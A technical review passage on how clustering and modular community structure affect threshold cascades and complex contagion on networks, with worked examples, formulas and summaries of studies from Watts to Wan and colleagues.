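# How clustering and community structure affect cascades on networks

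## What are cascades, clustering and modularity, and how are they modelled?

A cascade is a chain of activations that passes from neighbour to neighbour in a network. For example, people adopt a technology or belief because their friends have, and banks fail because their debtors have failed. Most shocks die out near where they start, but a few that look no different spread almost everywhere. In *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, Watts (2002) attributed this pattern to how the members that a single neighbour can activate are connected within the network. Much of the later work builds on his model.

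Clustering is the tendency of a node's neighbours to be linked to each other, forming triangles. Modularity is the division of a network into groups with many links inside them and few between them. Modules tend to confine a disease to the group where it began. But when each member needs several active neighbours before it becomes active, Nematzadeh, Ferrara and colleagues (2014) found in *Optimal Network Modularity for Information Diffusion* that an intermediate degree of modularity lets a cascade cover the network from the fewest starting points. This finding is relevant to anyone who divides a system into compartments to contain failures, whether its parts are banks, power stations or AI agents that exchange messages.

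### The threshold rule

A network consists of nodes joined in pairs by links. A node's degree, k, is the number of its neighbours, and z is the average degree. Each node is either active (it has adopted the behaviour, or has failed) or inactive, and a few nodes, the seeds, start active. In Watts's model, every other node has a threshold θ. It activates once at least a fraction θ of its neighbours are active, and then stays active. The process ends when no inactive node meets its threshold.

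A network of eight nodes, numbered 1 to 8, is small enough to apply the rule by hand. Among nodes 1 to 4, every pair is linked except 1 and 4. Among nodes 5 to 8, every pair is linked except 5 and 8. A single link between 4 and 5 joins the two halves. Nodes 1 and 8 therefore have two neighbours each, and the other six have three. Every node has a threshold of 0.4, so a node with two neighbours activates when one of them is active, since 1/2 is more than 0.4, but a node with three activates only when at least two are, since 1/3 is less than 0.4. If all nodes update together at each step, four choices of seed give these results.

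| Seeds | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Active at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | – | – | 1 of 8 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 of 8 |
| 1 and 8 | none | – | – | 2 of 8 |
| 2 and 6 | 1 and 8 | 3 and 7 | 4 and 5 | 8 of 8 |

A seed at node 2 activates node 1, which needs only one active neighbour. Node 3 then has two active neighbours and activates, followed by node 4. The spread stops at the link between nodes 4 and 5, because only one of node 5's three neighbours is active. Seeding all of nodes 1 to 4 would not help, because node 5 would still have only one active neighbour. If every threshold is lowered to 0.3, one active neighbour is enough to activate any node. A single seed at node 1, which activated no other node before, then activates the whole network in five steps.

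Authors differ on whether a node must reach its threshold or exceed it. The choice can matter only when θk is a whole number. For example, at θ = 0.4, a node with 20 neighbours needs eight active ones under Watts's wording and nine under the stricter version.

### Vulnerable nodes and the onset of cascades

Watts called a node vulnerable if one active neighbour can activate it, which means its degree is at most 1/θ. In the eight-node network, only nodes 1 and 8 are vulnerable at θ = 0.4, but all eight are vulnerable at θ = 0.3.

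A large, sparse random network has very few short loops, so a node near a lone seed will at first have at most one active neighbour. Early on, the cascade can therefore spread only through vulnerable nodes, which need just one active neighbour to activate. Watts argued that a small seed can therefore start a global cascade, one that reaches a non-vanishing fraction of a very large network, only if the vulnerable nodes form a connected cluster that also contains a non-vanishing fraction of the network.

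For the simplest case the condition takes three lines. Suppose that every node has exactly z neighbours and that the network has no triangles. Let F1 be the probability that a node activates when one of its neighbours is active. Activation reaches a node along one link, succeeds with probability F1, and then exposes the node's z − 1 other neighbours. Each activation thus leads on average to F1(z − 1) more. The chain can keep growing only if this number is above one, so cascades begin at

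F1 = 1/(z − 1).

With five neighbours per node, the chance that a single active neighbour is enough to activate a node must exceed one in four for a cascade to spread. *Cascades on a class of clustered random networks* (Hackett, Melnik and Gleeson, 2010) uses this value as the baseline for testing the effect of adding triangles.

When degrees vary, the same count becomes an average. Write p_k for the share of nodes with degree k and F(1/k) for the probability that such a node is vulnerable. A random link leads to a node of degree k with probability kp_k/z, and that node has k − 1 links left to pass activation on. Global cascades are then possible when

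(1/z) Σ k(k − 1) p_k F(1/k) > 1.

Extra links have opposing effects on this sum, since a node with more neighbours exposes more of them but is itself harder to tip. Watts found that cascades therefore occur only within a certain range of average degree. At θ = 0.18, where nodes with up to five neighbours are vulnerable, this range is from about one to about six. The network is fragmented below this range and has too few vulnerable nodes above it.

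The window need not close if thresholds vary from node to node. Meador-Woodruff and Ghoshal (2026) show in *Interplay Between Network Heterogeneity and Activation Thresholds in Global Cascades* that the outcome in highly connected networks depends on how many nodes have thresholds close to zero. More links keep helping the cascade if there are enough of these nodes, but eventually stop it if there are too few. Thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 1 lie exactly on the boundary between these two cases. They give F1 = 1/z, which is just below 1/(z − 1) however many neighbours each node has.

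### Simple and complex contagion

In simple contagion, each exposure acts independently, as with many infections. If one active neighbour activates a node with probability ν, then m active neighbours activate it with probability 1 − (1 − ν)^m. A node with a 20 per cent chance of activating after one exposure therefore has a 36 per cent chance after two. In complex contagion, the second exposure raises the probability by more than it would if exposures were independent. This means that F2 > 1 − (1 − F1)², where F1 and F2 are the probabilities of activation with one and two active neighbours.

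*Social Norm Diffusion in Societies* (2026) lists gossip, job advice and contagious disease as simple contagions, and argues that people may need approval from several others before they adopt behaviour with substantial costs or risks. Contagion can also fall between these two types. *Institutional Harm through Threshold Cascades* (2026) describes a general model in which agents add up their recent exposures. The model behaves like disease spread at one extreme and like a threshold rule at the other.

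Not every threshold model is complex contagion. At θ = 0.3, activation spreads through the eight-node network exactly as an infection that always passes between neighbours would. At θ = 0.4, the six nodes with three neighbours have F1 = 0 and F2 = 1, which is the most extreme form of complex contagion. A population with mixed thresholds falls in between. If thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and each node has four neighbours, F1 is 0.25 and F2 is 0.5, slightly above the 0.44 that independent exposures would give.

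### Measuring clustering and modularity

The clustering coefficient, C, is the fraction of connected triples that close into triangles, where a connected triple is a node together with two of its neighbours. Newman (2009), in *Random graphs with clustering*, writes it as three times the number of triangles divided by the number of connected triples, because each triangle contains three triples. The eight-node network has four triangles (1-2-3, 2-3-4, 5-6-7 and 6-7-8). Its two nodes of degree two contribute one triple each and its six nodes of degree three contribute three each, for a total of 20, so C = (3 × 4)/20 = 0.6. Some papers instead calculate the fraction for each node and average the results, which gives 0.67 here, so values from different papers may not be comparable.

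Modularity, Q, belongs to a network together with a particular way of dividing it. Newman, in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, describes it, up to a constant, as the number of links inside groups minus the number one would expect if links fell at random. As a share of all m links,

Q = Σ [ (links inside the module)/m − (sum of degrees in the module / 2m)² ],

with the sum running over the modules. Divide the eight nodes into 1–4 and 5–8. Ten of the eleven links fall inside a module, and each module holds half of all the degrees, so Q = 10/11 − (1/4 + 1/4) = 0.41.

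Deleting the link between 2 and 3 and the link between 6 and 7 shows that C and Q measure different things. Each half becomes a square with no triangles, so C drops from 0.6 to 0. But eight of the nine remaining links still lie inside a module, so Q barely changes, to 0.39.

The reverse case is a lattice. Place 1,000 nodes in a ring and link each to the two nearest on either side. Half of all connected triples close, so C = 0.5, but no node is more of a boundary than any other and the ring has no distinct modules. Q, awkwardly, can still be high. Cut the ring into 25 arcs of 40 nodes and Q comes to 0.92; shift every cut by one node and it comes to 0.92 again. This is a general property of lattices: *Modularity of regular and treelike graphs* (2016) *Modularity of regular and treelike graphs* (2016)

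 cites a proof that the best attainable Q of a lattice approaches 1, the maximum, as the lattice grows. A high Q is therefore no proof that a network has real divisions.

The same caution applies to random networks. For a network with ten links per node and no built-in groups, the bounds collected in *Modularity and random graphs* (McDiarmid and Skerman, 2025) imply that some division scores at least 0.21, and an estimate from physics puts the best score near 0.31. The latter figure is at the lower end of the 0.3 to 0.7 range that *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks* gives as typical of networks with communities. So it matters whether a reported Q is for modules known in advance or for the best division a search found.

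The vocabulary adds to the confusion because some writers use "clustering" to mean community structure, as *Community structure in social and biological networks* warns. In a figure caption, Nematzadeh and colleagues describe networks with stronger and weaker modules as having different "degrees of clustering".

### The random network with two modules

Most of the theory uses the stochastic block model, a random network with built-in groups, to vary modularity while holding other things steady. The version with two equal modules splits the nodes evenly between modules A and B. A fraction μ of the M links, called the mixing fraction, connects random pairs of nodes in different modules, and the rest connect random pairs in the same module. At μ = 0 the modules are separate networks, and at μ = 1/2 the division has no effect on which nodes are linked. A fraction 1 − μ of the links falls inside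 modules, compared with the half expected by chance, so Q = 1/2 − μ, as Peng, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2020) note in *Network Modularity Controls the Speed of Information Diffusion*. The formula also fits the eight-node network, where one link in eleven is a bridge between modules and Q = 1/2 − 1/11 ≈ 0.41.

Large networks of this kind have almost no triangles. The chance that two neighbours of a node are themselves linked is roughly

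C ≈ (2z/N)(1 − μ)[(1 − μ)² + 3μ²],

where N is the number of nodes. Peng and colleagues simulate 100,000 nodes with ten links each. At μ = 0.1 such a network has Q = 0.4 and a C of about 0.00015. Triangles appear only when the modules are small or dense enough for a node's neighbours to run into one another. Nematzadeh and colleagues tested one such case, with 1,024 nodes and 200 links per node, and measured C at 0.38 for μ = 0.01 and 0.226 for μ = 0.23, which is what the formula predicts. Whatever modules do to a cascade in the large, sparse networks, triangles cannot be the reason.

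Clustering and modularity usually occur together in observed networks, which is why people conflate them. Orman, Labatut and Cherifi (2012), in *An Empirical Study of the Relation Between Community Structure and Transitivity*, generated networks of 5,000 nodes with many modules of unequal size. In one family, C fell from about 0.6 to almost zero as the share of links between modules rose. Field data alone will therefore seldom show which of the two properties made a cascade large.

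### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

"Larger" or "easier" cascades can mean four things. We can calculate a value for each in the eight-node network at θ = 0.4 if we count a cascade that reaches half the nodes as large.

| Outcome | Value in the eight-node network | Studied by |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that one random seed starts a large cascade | 1/2 (seeds 2, 3, 6 and 7 succeed) | Watts |
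| Expected final size | 2.5 nodes, from one random seed | Hackett and colleagues |
| Smallest seed fraction that activates the whole network | 2 of 8, if well placed | Nematzadeh and colleagues |
| Speed | 1/4 of the network per step, from seeds 2 and 6 | Peng and colleagues |

The probability of a global cascade and its size can move in opposite directions. Near the upper edge of his cascade window, Watts saw only one global cascade in 1,000 trials, but it reached almost the whole network. The probability depends on how many nodes belong to the vulnerable cluster or border on it. The size depends on how much of the network is connected, because once a cascade has filled the vulnerable cluster, other nodes have several active neighbours and activate too. The cascade condition determines neither the probability nor the size. As Meador-Woodruff and Ghoshal stress, it establishes only that a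 global cascade can happen.

The number of seeds also matters. McSweeney (2015), in *Single-Seed Cascades on Clustered Networks*, points out that Hackett and colleagues start their simulations with 100 seeds among 100,000 nodes, which is a tiny fraction of the network but a large number of seeds. If each seed independently had a 5 per cent chance of starting a global cascade, at least one of the 100 would start one in more than 99 per cent of runs. Such simulations therefore measure how far a cascade spreads but reveal little about how often a single seed would start one. Several seeds can also combine to activate a node that none of them could activate alone.

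The smallest sufficient seed fraction depends on where the seeds are. Nematzadeh and colleagues choose seeds at random within one module, which makes a cascade harder to start than if they chose the best nodes, and also differs from scattering seeds over the whole network. Peng and colleagues define speed as the growth in the active fraction divided by the number of steps until nothing changes. In their main simulations they update only 1 per cent of the nodes at each step, whereas Nematzadeh and colleagues update all of them, so the step counts in the two studies are not directly comparable.

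## When do triangles help a cascade and when do they hinder it?

If two neighbours of an active node are linked, the three nodes form a triangle. The link between the neighbours cannot carry activation to any node beyond them, so the triangle reduces the cascade's reach. But if one neighbour activates, the link gives the other a second active neighbour. Triangles help a cascade when this second exposure makes up for the lost reach. In networks where all nodes have the same degree, this never happens with simple contagion. With complex contagion, it depends on that degree and on how many nodes need exactly two active neighbours to activate.

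### Random networks built from links and triangles

Ordinary large random networks have almost no triangles. In 2009 Newman and Joel Miller independently added them by building networks from triangles as well as single links. Each node gets s link ends and t triangle corners. Random pairs of link ends form single links and random trios of corners form triangles, so the node has degree s + 2t. The triangles almost never share a link, and other short loops are rare. From any node, the network therefore branches out like a tree, except that some branches come in linked pairs. Calculations designed for trees still work with a small correction for each pair.

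Networks whose triangles share no links can have only limited clustering. A node with an even degree k then belongs to at most k/2 triangles, so the clustering coefficient C cannot exceed 1/(k − 1) if all nodes have that degree. With ten neighbours per node, the limit is 0.11. Triangles in observed networks often share links, which allows much higher values. *Algorithms for Generating Large-scale Clustered Random Graphs* (2013) describes a real network whose 5.6 million triangles occupy only 53 per cent of its links. With Newman's method, the same number of triangles would occupy 95 per cent of the links.

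### The counting argument

Hackett and colleagues used these networks, in which every node has z neighbours, to weigh the lost reach against the second exposure. Early in a cascade, we can take one active node and two of its neighbours, and count the links that lead onwards from whichever of the two activate.

If the two neighbours are not linked, each activates with probability F1 and then has z − 1 other links. The expected number of onward links is 2F1(z − 1).

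If two neighbours of the same node are linked, each has only z − 2 links leading out of the triangle, and the cascade can continue in three ways.

| What happens in the triangle | Probability | Onward links |
|---|---|---|
| Both neighbours activate directly | F1² | 2(z − 2) |
| One activates directly, then tips the other | 2F1(F2 − F1) | 2(z − 2) |
| One activates directly, the other never does | 2F1(1 − F2) | z − 2 |

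The difference F2 − F1 is the share of nodes that two active neighbours can tip but one cannot. Multiplying each probability by its number of links and adding the results gives

2F1(z − 2)(F2 − F1 + 1).

This is larger than 2F1(z − 1) when

F2 − F1 > 1/(z − 2).

Without triangles, cascades begin at F1 = 1/(z − 1). Substituting that value gives the condition for triangles to help at the point where cascades are only just possible:

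F2 > (2z − 3)/((z − 2)(z − 1)).

At z = 3 the condition requires F2 to be 1.5, which is impossible for a probability. The triangle cuts each neighbour's onward links from two to one, and even if the other neighbour always joined the cascade, that would only offset the loss. At z = 5 the condition requires an F2 of about 0.58. Bond percolation, a simple contagion in which each link transmits independently with a fixed probability, gives only 0.44. It falls short at every other degree too, because its F2 − F1 equals F1(1 − F1), or (z − 2)/(z − 1)² at the onset, which is always less than the required 1/(z − 2).

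A complex contagion can also fail the test. In the earlier example of a mildly complex contagion, with thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 1 and four neighbours per node, F2 − F1 is 0.25, but it would have to exceed 0.5. The two neighbours supply an average of 1.25 onward links if they are linked to each other and 1.5 if they are not, so triangles slow this contagion down.

Hackett and colleagues then examined thresholds that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a mean set separately for each z so that F1 = 1/(z − 1). Using their formulas, they found that clustering enlarges cascades when z is strictly between 3 and 29 and shrinks them otherwise.

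| Neighbours per node (z) | F2 needed | F2 in simple contagion | F2 with their thresholds | Onward links with a triangle, relative to none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.91 | 1.24 |
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 1.16 |
| 20 | 0.108 | 0.102 | 0.131 | 1.02 |
| 29 | 0.073 | 0.070 | 0.072 | 1.00 |

The advantage fades at high degrees because a second active neighbour adds little to the fraction of neighbours that are active. For a node with 29 neighbours, it raises that fraction from 1/29 to 2/29, or from 3.4 to 6.9 per cent. Only 3.67 per cent of nodes have thresholds in that range, just below the 3.70 per cent that the condition requires. The upper limit is much less important than the lower one because triangles make almost no difference at z = 29 but remove a quarter of the onward links at z = 3.

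Simulations on networks of 100,000 nodes agreed with the prediction in the two cases that Hackett and colleagues show. More clustering made cascades smaller at z = 3 and larger at z = 5. They also report similar results for other standard deviations.

The counting argument applies to the start of a cascade, when active nodes are rare, and may not predict the final size. Coupechoux and Lelarge (2012), in *How Clustering Affects Epidemics in Random Networks*, studied separately whether global cascades can occur and how large they become. They added clustering by replacing some nodes with cliques, groups in which every pair is linked. A node with r neighbours becomes a clique of r nodes, each of which takes over one of the original links. In sparsely connected networks, clustering hindered threshold cascades. In highly connected ones, it made global cascades possible under a wider range of conditions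 but reduced the number of nodes they reached. A designer's decision to add clustering to limit the damage from a failure could therefore depend on whether the aim is to make large cascades rarer or smaller.

### Why the comparison needs equal degrees

Giving every node the same degree keeps us from mistaking an effect of the degree distribution for an effect of clustering. Newman's original paper compared networks with the same average degree and found that clustering helped a simple contagion spread. Gleeson, Melnik and Hackett (2009), in *How clustering affects the bond percolation threshold in complex networks*, pointed out that the networks had different degree distributions. Each triangle adds two to a node's degree, so the networks with more triangles had more nodes of very high and very low degree, and high-degree nodes help a simple contagion spread.

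Adding triangles to the network in Newman's example makes its degrees more uneven, which helps a contagion more than the triangles hinder it. The average degree is two, and each node's numbers of single links and triangles vary at random around their averages. Without triangles, a contagion can spread widely once each link transmits with a probability above 0.5. With enough triangles to make C = 0.3, this critical probability falls to about 0.41. In a network with the same degrees as the clustered one but no triangles, it is 0.35.

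Comparing networks with the same degrees still doesn't isolate the effect of triangles, because triangles also affect which nodes are neighbours. Each corner of a triangle is linked to the other two, so nodes with many triangles tend to be linked to each other. In an example from Gleeson and colleagues, half the nodes have two neighbours and half have three, and 90 per cent of the first group are in triangles but only 10 per cent of the second. A node with two neighbours uses both its links to form a triangle, so many of these nodes end up in isolated groups of three. The nodes with three neighbours are then linked mainly to each other, and a simple contagion spreads among them more easily than it would in an unclustered network with the same degrees.

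To separate the two effects, Gleeson and colleagues cut all the triangle links and randomly paired their loose ends without forming new triangles. This preserved the correlations between the degrees of linked nodes. Compared with the rewired networks, triangles always made spreading harder or left it unchanged. Hackett and colleagues derived their condition using networks in which all nodes have the same degree, because neither the degree distribution nor these correlations can then change. Observed networks with different amounts of clustering may also differ in degrees and correlations, so comparing them reveals little about the effect of triangles unless the comparison controls for both.

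### Starting from a single seed

Even when the average is above one, a cascade can die out by chance in its first few steps. McSweeney calculated the probability that one random seed starts a global cascade in a network where every link belongs to a triangle and every node has the same θ. He modeled the cascade as a branching process, which is similar to a family tree, and found the probability that it dies out.

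The members of this family are pairs of nodes. Each triangle below an active node contains a pair of linked neighbours, and one (type 1) or both (type 2) may activate. A pair with no active node has no descendants. The types need separate treatment because they lead to different numbers of further triangles. If only one node in a pair activates, a single active neighbour was enough to activate it, so it must have a low degree. A type 2 pair can also include a higher-degree node that activated only because both its parent and its partner were active. McSweeney wrote an equation for the extinction probability of each type in terms of the types it produces, and solved the two equations together.

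The condition for a global cascade to be possible at all has a simple form. Let v1 be the probability that a node reached through a triangle is vulnerable, meaning that one active neighbour can tip it, and let v2 be the probability that it needs exactly two. Let n1 and n2 be the average numbers of further triangles to which these two kinds of node belong. McSweeney's condition then reduces to

2v1(n1 + v2n2) > 1.

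When a cascade reaches a triangle through one active node, either of the other two nodes may be vulnerable. Each vulnerable node leads to n1 further triangles on average. With probability v2, the third node needs exactly two active neighbours, in which case it activates too and leads to n2 more triangles on average.

McSweeney calculated this for nodes that belong to three triangles on average, with random variation between nodes. At θ = 0.19 the left-hand side is 1.01, with 0.30 from vulnerable nodes and 0.71 from nodes that need two active neighbours. At θ = 0.21 a node with ten neighbours needs three active neighbours rather than two, and the total falls to 0.75. (The paper prints 0.98, which does not follow from its formula, but both values are below one.) An unclustered network with the same degrees has a value of 0.50 at both thresholds. So at θ = 0.19 a lone seed can start a global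 cascade in the network with triangles but not in the unclustered one.

McSweeney found that, over a wider range of thresholds, clustering lowers the probability of a global cascade when the threshold θ is low and raises it when θ is higher. At very low thresholds every node is vulnerable, and a seed fails to start a global cascade only if it lies outside the network's giant component, the connected part that contains a non-vanishing fraction of all nodes. Triangles make this component smaller because they use links to join nodes that are already connected. With one triangle per node on average, the component holds about 55 per cent of the nodes, compared with 63 per cent in the unclustered network with the same degrees. At higher thresholds fewer nodes are vulnerable, and the cascade depends increasingly on nodes that need two active neighbours. These nodes have higher degrees, so each one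 that activates exposes more of the network.

For each setting, he checked the theory against 200 simulated cascades on networks of 10,000 nodes. The simulations often produced global cascades more frequently than the theory predicted. The theory assumes an infinite network, but in a finite one longer loops soon lead the cascade back to nodes it has already exposed, giving them a second active neighbour.

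### Cascades without a giant vulnerable cluster

McSweeney's example at θ = 0.19 contradicts Watts's conjecture that a small seed can start a global cascade only if the vulnerable nodes form a giant connected cluster. In *Complex Contagions and hybrid phase transitions in unclustered and clustered random networks*, Miller (2015) showed that the conjecture holds for random networks without triangles but fails for those with triangles.

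In networks without triangles, a cascade that has filled a small vulnerable cluster can spread further only if a node outside the cluster has two neighbours in it. Such a node would complete a short loop, and these networks have almost no short loops.

A triangle supplies the missing loop. Suppose that one corner is active, the second is vulnerable and the third needs two active neighbours. The first corner activates the second, and together they activate the third, which then exposes its neighbours in other triangles. If every node belongs to K triangles, and thresholds do not depend on where a node is, cascades are possible when

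2P1(1 + P2)(K − 1) > 1,

where P1 and P2 are the shares of nodes that need exactly one and exactly two active neighbours. The vulnerable nodes form a giant cluster by themselves only if 2P1(K − 1) > 1. Any network that meets the first condition but not the second is a counterexample to the conjecture.

For example, suppose every node belongs to three triangles, and 15 per cent of nodes are vulnerable, meaning they need only one active neighbour to activate, while the rest need two. Counting only the vulnerable nodes gives 0.60, well below the 1 required for a giant cluster. The full expression gives 1.11, so a small seed can start a global cascade. If the same nodes had six single links each, each activation would cause only 0.75 more on average, and the cascade would die out.

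Miller's comparison with unclustered networks leads back to the counting argument. When every node belongs to K triangles, triangles make it easier for cascades to start if P2 > 1/(2(K − 1)). Since each node has z = 2K neighbours, this condition is equivalent to F2 − F1 > 1/(z − 2).

Triangles can also block a cascade completely. Suppose every node activates only when all but one of its neighbours are active. The first node to activate in any triangle would still have two inactive neighbours there, so a cascade cannot enter a triangle from outside. Miller extends this to a clique of c nodes. The first member to activate can have at most k − c + 1 active neighbours, where k is its degree, because the other c − 1 members are still inactive. If every member needs more than that, the clique stays inactive unless it contains a seed. For example, a cascade cannot enter a clique of four nodes from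 outside if each node has six neighbours and needs four of them to be active.

These calculations all assume that a node needing two active neighbours never activates after only one. If nodes occasionally adopt below the threshold, the comparison changes, because a cascade can then spread through links that offer no second exposure.

### Larger cliques and other motifs

A larger clique has more redundant links than a triangle but can also provide a third or fourth exposure. *Cascades on clique-based graphs* (Hackett and Gleeson, 2012) extends the cascade equations to networks in which each node belongs to at most one clique, of any size. In its examples, where nodes have three neighbours on average, the critical transmission probability for a simple contagion is 0.33 without clustering. It rises to 0.35 when most nodes with enough neighbours are in triangles, and to 0.42 when all nodes with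 at least three neighbours are in cliques of four.

Clustering also made threshold cascades smaller in these networks, whatever the average threshold. This agrees with the earlier result for z = 3, but degrees vary between nodes here, so correlations may explain part of the difference. Hackett and Gleeson then weighted the influence of members of a node's own clique at 1.3 and that of outsiders at 0.85. With these weights, clustering made cascades larger when the average threshold was above about 0.26. Whether a tight group helps a cascade can therefore depend on how much more its members trust each other than they trust outsiders.

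*A multi-type branching process method for modelling complex contagion on clustered networks* (Keating, Gleeson and O'Sullivan, 2021) compares networks with different clique sizes but the same degree. Every node has six neighbours, arranged as six single links, three triangles or two cliques of four, which give clustering coefficients C of 0, 0.2 and 0.4 respectively. Each active node gets one chance to activate each neighbour and then stops spreading the contagion. The parameter α sets the strength of reinforcement. Each failed exposure multiplies the next exposure's chance of failing by 1 − α, so the contagion is simple at α = 0.

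They found that each arrangement has a range of conditions in which it alone allows global cascades. Single links do best when reinforcement is weak, triangles when it is moderate and cliques of four when it is strong. Their equations give a change from single links to triangles at α ≈ 0.14 and from triangles to cliques of four at α ≈ 0.21, so triangles do best only in a narrow range. The first change occurs exactly where F2 reaches 0.45, the value required at z = 6 according to the counting argument. The amount of clustering that best helps a cascade therefore depends on how strongly repeated exposure matters.

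*Random graphs with arbitrary clustering and their applications* (2020) allows squares and other shapes as building blocks alongside triangles. A square has a clustering coefficient of zero but can still provide a second exposure, since two neighbours of an active node may share another neighbour at the opposite corner. That node gets two active neighbours only if both nodes in between activate, so the reinforcement is less reliable than in a triangle. C can therefore miss some of the loops that matter to a complex contagion.

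Applying these methods to observed networks requires a further approximation. *A generating-function approach to modelling complex contagion on clustered networks* (Keating, Gleeson and O'Sullivan, 2022) divides a network's links among cliques that share no links, then calculates the full distribution of cascade sizes. This allows for nodes with different numbers of links and triangles, but it cannot represent triangles that overlap. Overlap may matter a great deal. In a strip of triangles where each shares a link with the next, two active nodes at one end are enough to activate the next node, which helps to activate the one after it. The cascade can travel the whole strip even if every node needs two active neighbours, so that none is vulnerable. Miller calls the absence of such wide bridges a significant weakness of the triangle networks. Results from these networks could therefore understate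 how much clustering helps complex contagion.

### Which loops make the size jump

Second exposures can come from triangles, but also from two branches of a cascade that separate near the seed, travel through different parts of the network and meet again at the same node. Keating and Hébert-Dufresne (2025), in *Loops, not groups*, asked which of these sources explains why, in complex contagion, the size of a global cascade can jump abruptly instead of growing smoothly from zero as transmission becomes slightly easier.

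Keating and Hébert-Dufresne used networks whose nodes had 6.5 neighbours on average and belonged to between one and three triangles. In their model, a first exposure activates a node with probability T. A second exposure within a triangle can be more effective, and it can arise in two ways. Either one active corner activates another and both then expose the third, or two corners become active through separate chains from outside the triangle. They could strengthen either kind of second exposure while leaving the other as it would be in a simple contagion. The strengthened kind had the same effect as ten independent exposures.

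Strengthening only the first kind of reinforcement made global cascades larger and more likely, but their size still grew smoothly from zero. Strengthening the second kind, alone or together with the first, made their size jump. The probability that a seed starts a global cascade rose smoothly even when both kinds were strengthened.

The two kinds of reinforcement act at different stages. Reinforcement inside a triangle works from the first few steps, when there is only one chain of activation, so it affects whether a small seed can get started. Separate chains seldom meet in a large network until a substantial fraction of it is active. Once they do, each new activation makes further meetings more likely, and the cascade can rapidly grow much larger. Simulations on networks of 2,000 to 2 million nodes supported this explanation, because the transmission probability at which cascade size jumped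 shifted with network size in line with the length of the shortest loops.

The F2 condition identifies when triangles help a few active nodes start a global cascade, which is only part of what makes a complex contagion dangerous. Removing the triangles could prevent some of these cascades, but the long loops would remain, and a cascade that began from a larger group of seeds could still grow abruptly.

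## Does clustering still help when adoption is uncertain?

The best-known evidence that clustering helps people adopt a behaviour comes from Centola's *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment* (2010). Centola recruited 1,528 people from health websites and gave each six or eight anonymous "health buddies". Participants could not contact their buddies, but whenever someone registered for a health forum that only participants could see, that person's buddies received an email inviting them to join.

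Each of the six trials compared two networks of the same size (98, 128 or 144 people each). One was a clustered lattice, in which a person's buddies were often each other's buddies. The other was a random network, made by rewiring the lattice so that everyone kept the same number of buddies but those buddies were rarely connected to each other. Centola randomly assigned people to the two networks, started each network with one random seed and observed them for three weeks.

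On average, 54 per cent of people registered in the clustered networks, where the behaviour spread more than four times as fast, and 38 per cent in the random ones. The clustered network did better in every trial, according to NDG's *Spreading Behavior Online*, a summary from Centola's research group. A second invitation made people significantly more likely to register than the first alone, and a third had a smaller effect. More than 30 per cent of those who registered after two invitations returned to the forum, compared with fewer than 15 per cent of those who registered after one.

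The networks were small and registering took almost no effort. Centola expected more demanding behaviours, such as dieting or vaccination, to depend even more on clustering, but the experiment could not test this. It does show that one invitation was sometimes enough, since each network had only one seed and the first people to register had heard from nobody else.

### Rare adoptions below the threshold

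The experiment was based on a stricter theory. In the threshold model that Centola and Michael Macy published in 2007, people with too few adopting neighbours never adopt, which puts random networks at a disadvantage to clustered ones. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (Eckles, Mossel and colleagues, 2018) showed that random networks can have the advantage if people occasionally adopt after a single exposure.

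Their argument starts with a ring of n nodes, each linked to the two nearest nodes on each side. A node activates once two of its neighbours are active. From two adjacent seeds, the active stretch grows by one node at each end per step, so it covers the ring in about n/2 steps. If random links replace each node's links to its second-nearest neighbours, keeping the average degree at four, the next node beyond the active stretch usually has only one active neighbour, and the cascade stops.

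Suppose, however, that a node with one active neighbour activates with a small probability q at each step. The stretch then grows again, and each node that joins it adds roughly two random links. Once the stretch contains roughly √n nodes, two of these links probably lead to the same distant node, which activates and starts a stretch of its own. The whole process takes time of order √n/q, up to a slowly growing factor, while the clustered ring takes time proportional to n. For large n, the cascade spreads faster with random links if q is well above 1/√n, which is 0.1 per cent in a network of a million nodes. If activation normally takes three active neighbours, the corresponding value is 1 per cent.

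These results are for very large networks and leave out constants. With the constants in the proof, rewiring is guaranteed to speed up the cascade in a network of a million nodes only if q is above about 11 per cent. The true crossover may be much lower. In simulations with 500 nodes, rewiring slowed the cascade when q was very small and sped it up when q was larger.

Eckles and colleagues also simulated cascades on networks from villages in China, India and Uganda and on Facebook networks from American colleges. A person with two adopting neighbours always adopted, and a person with one had a 5 per cent chance of adopting at each step. Randomly rewiring a tenth of the links shortened the average time to reach 90 per cent of the network. Adoption also spread faster when links were added at random than when the added links closed triangles. In the Chinese villages, adding 10 per cent more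 links at random sped up adoption more than adding 25 per cent more links that closed triangles.

Rewiring a tenth of the links leaves most of the original network in place, so these simulations do not show that clustering is useless. Eckles and colleagues proved that adding random links to the ring without removing any of its own reduces the time to cover it from order n to about n^(2/3), even when nobody ever adopts after a single exposure. The ring's own links supply the reinforcement, and the random links carry the cascade to new places.

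### How long people stay influential

In the main model of Eckles and colleagues, adopters never stop influencing their neighbours. The whole network therefore activates eventually for any positive q, and the choice of network affects only the speed. If influence fades, a cascade can die out before the next rare adoption occurs, so the choice of network also affects how far it spreads.

Sassine and Rahmandad (2024), in *How Does Network Structure Impact Socially Reinforced Diffusion?*, agree that even a low chance of adopting after one contact favours random networks. But they find that this advantage weakens when adopters return to their old practice, when they stop promoting the new one and, especially, when potential adopters lose interest. All of these shorten the time available to persuade someone. In a cluster, two friends who adopt at about the same time can both reach a third while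 that person is still paying attention. On a random network, the second exposure usually takes a longer route and may come too late.

Reversals matter to the proof by Eckles and colleagues for a similar reason. Nodes at the ends of an active stretch can drop out before the stretch is long enough to start another, so the result requires the probability of a reversal at each step to be much lower than 1/√n.

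### The trade-off between reach and reinforcement

Wan, Riedl and Lazer (2024), in *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off*, brought these factors into one model. Each exposure gives a person a chance to adopt, which depends on c, the number of different influential neighbours the person has encountered so far:

- p1 if c is at least 1 but below the reinforcement threshold i;
- p2 if c is i or more.

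Here i is a number of neighbours, not a fraction. Adopters influence each neighbour once per step for T steps, then stop, though they remain adopters. Because c is a running total, the exposures need not happen at the same time. If p1 = p2, the contagion is simple. If p1 = 0 and p2 = 1, the model is the strict threshold model. Wan and colleagues simulated the full range between these cases, always with p1 ≤ p2.

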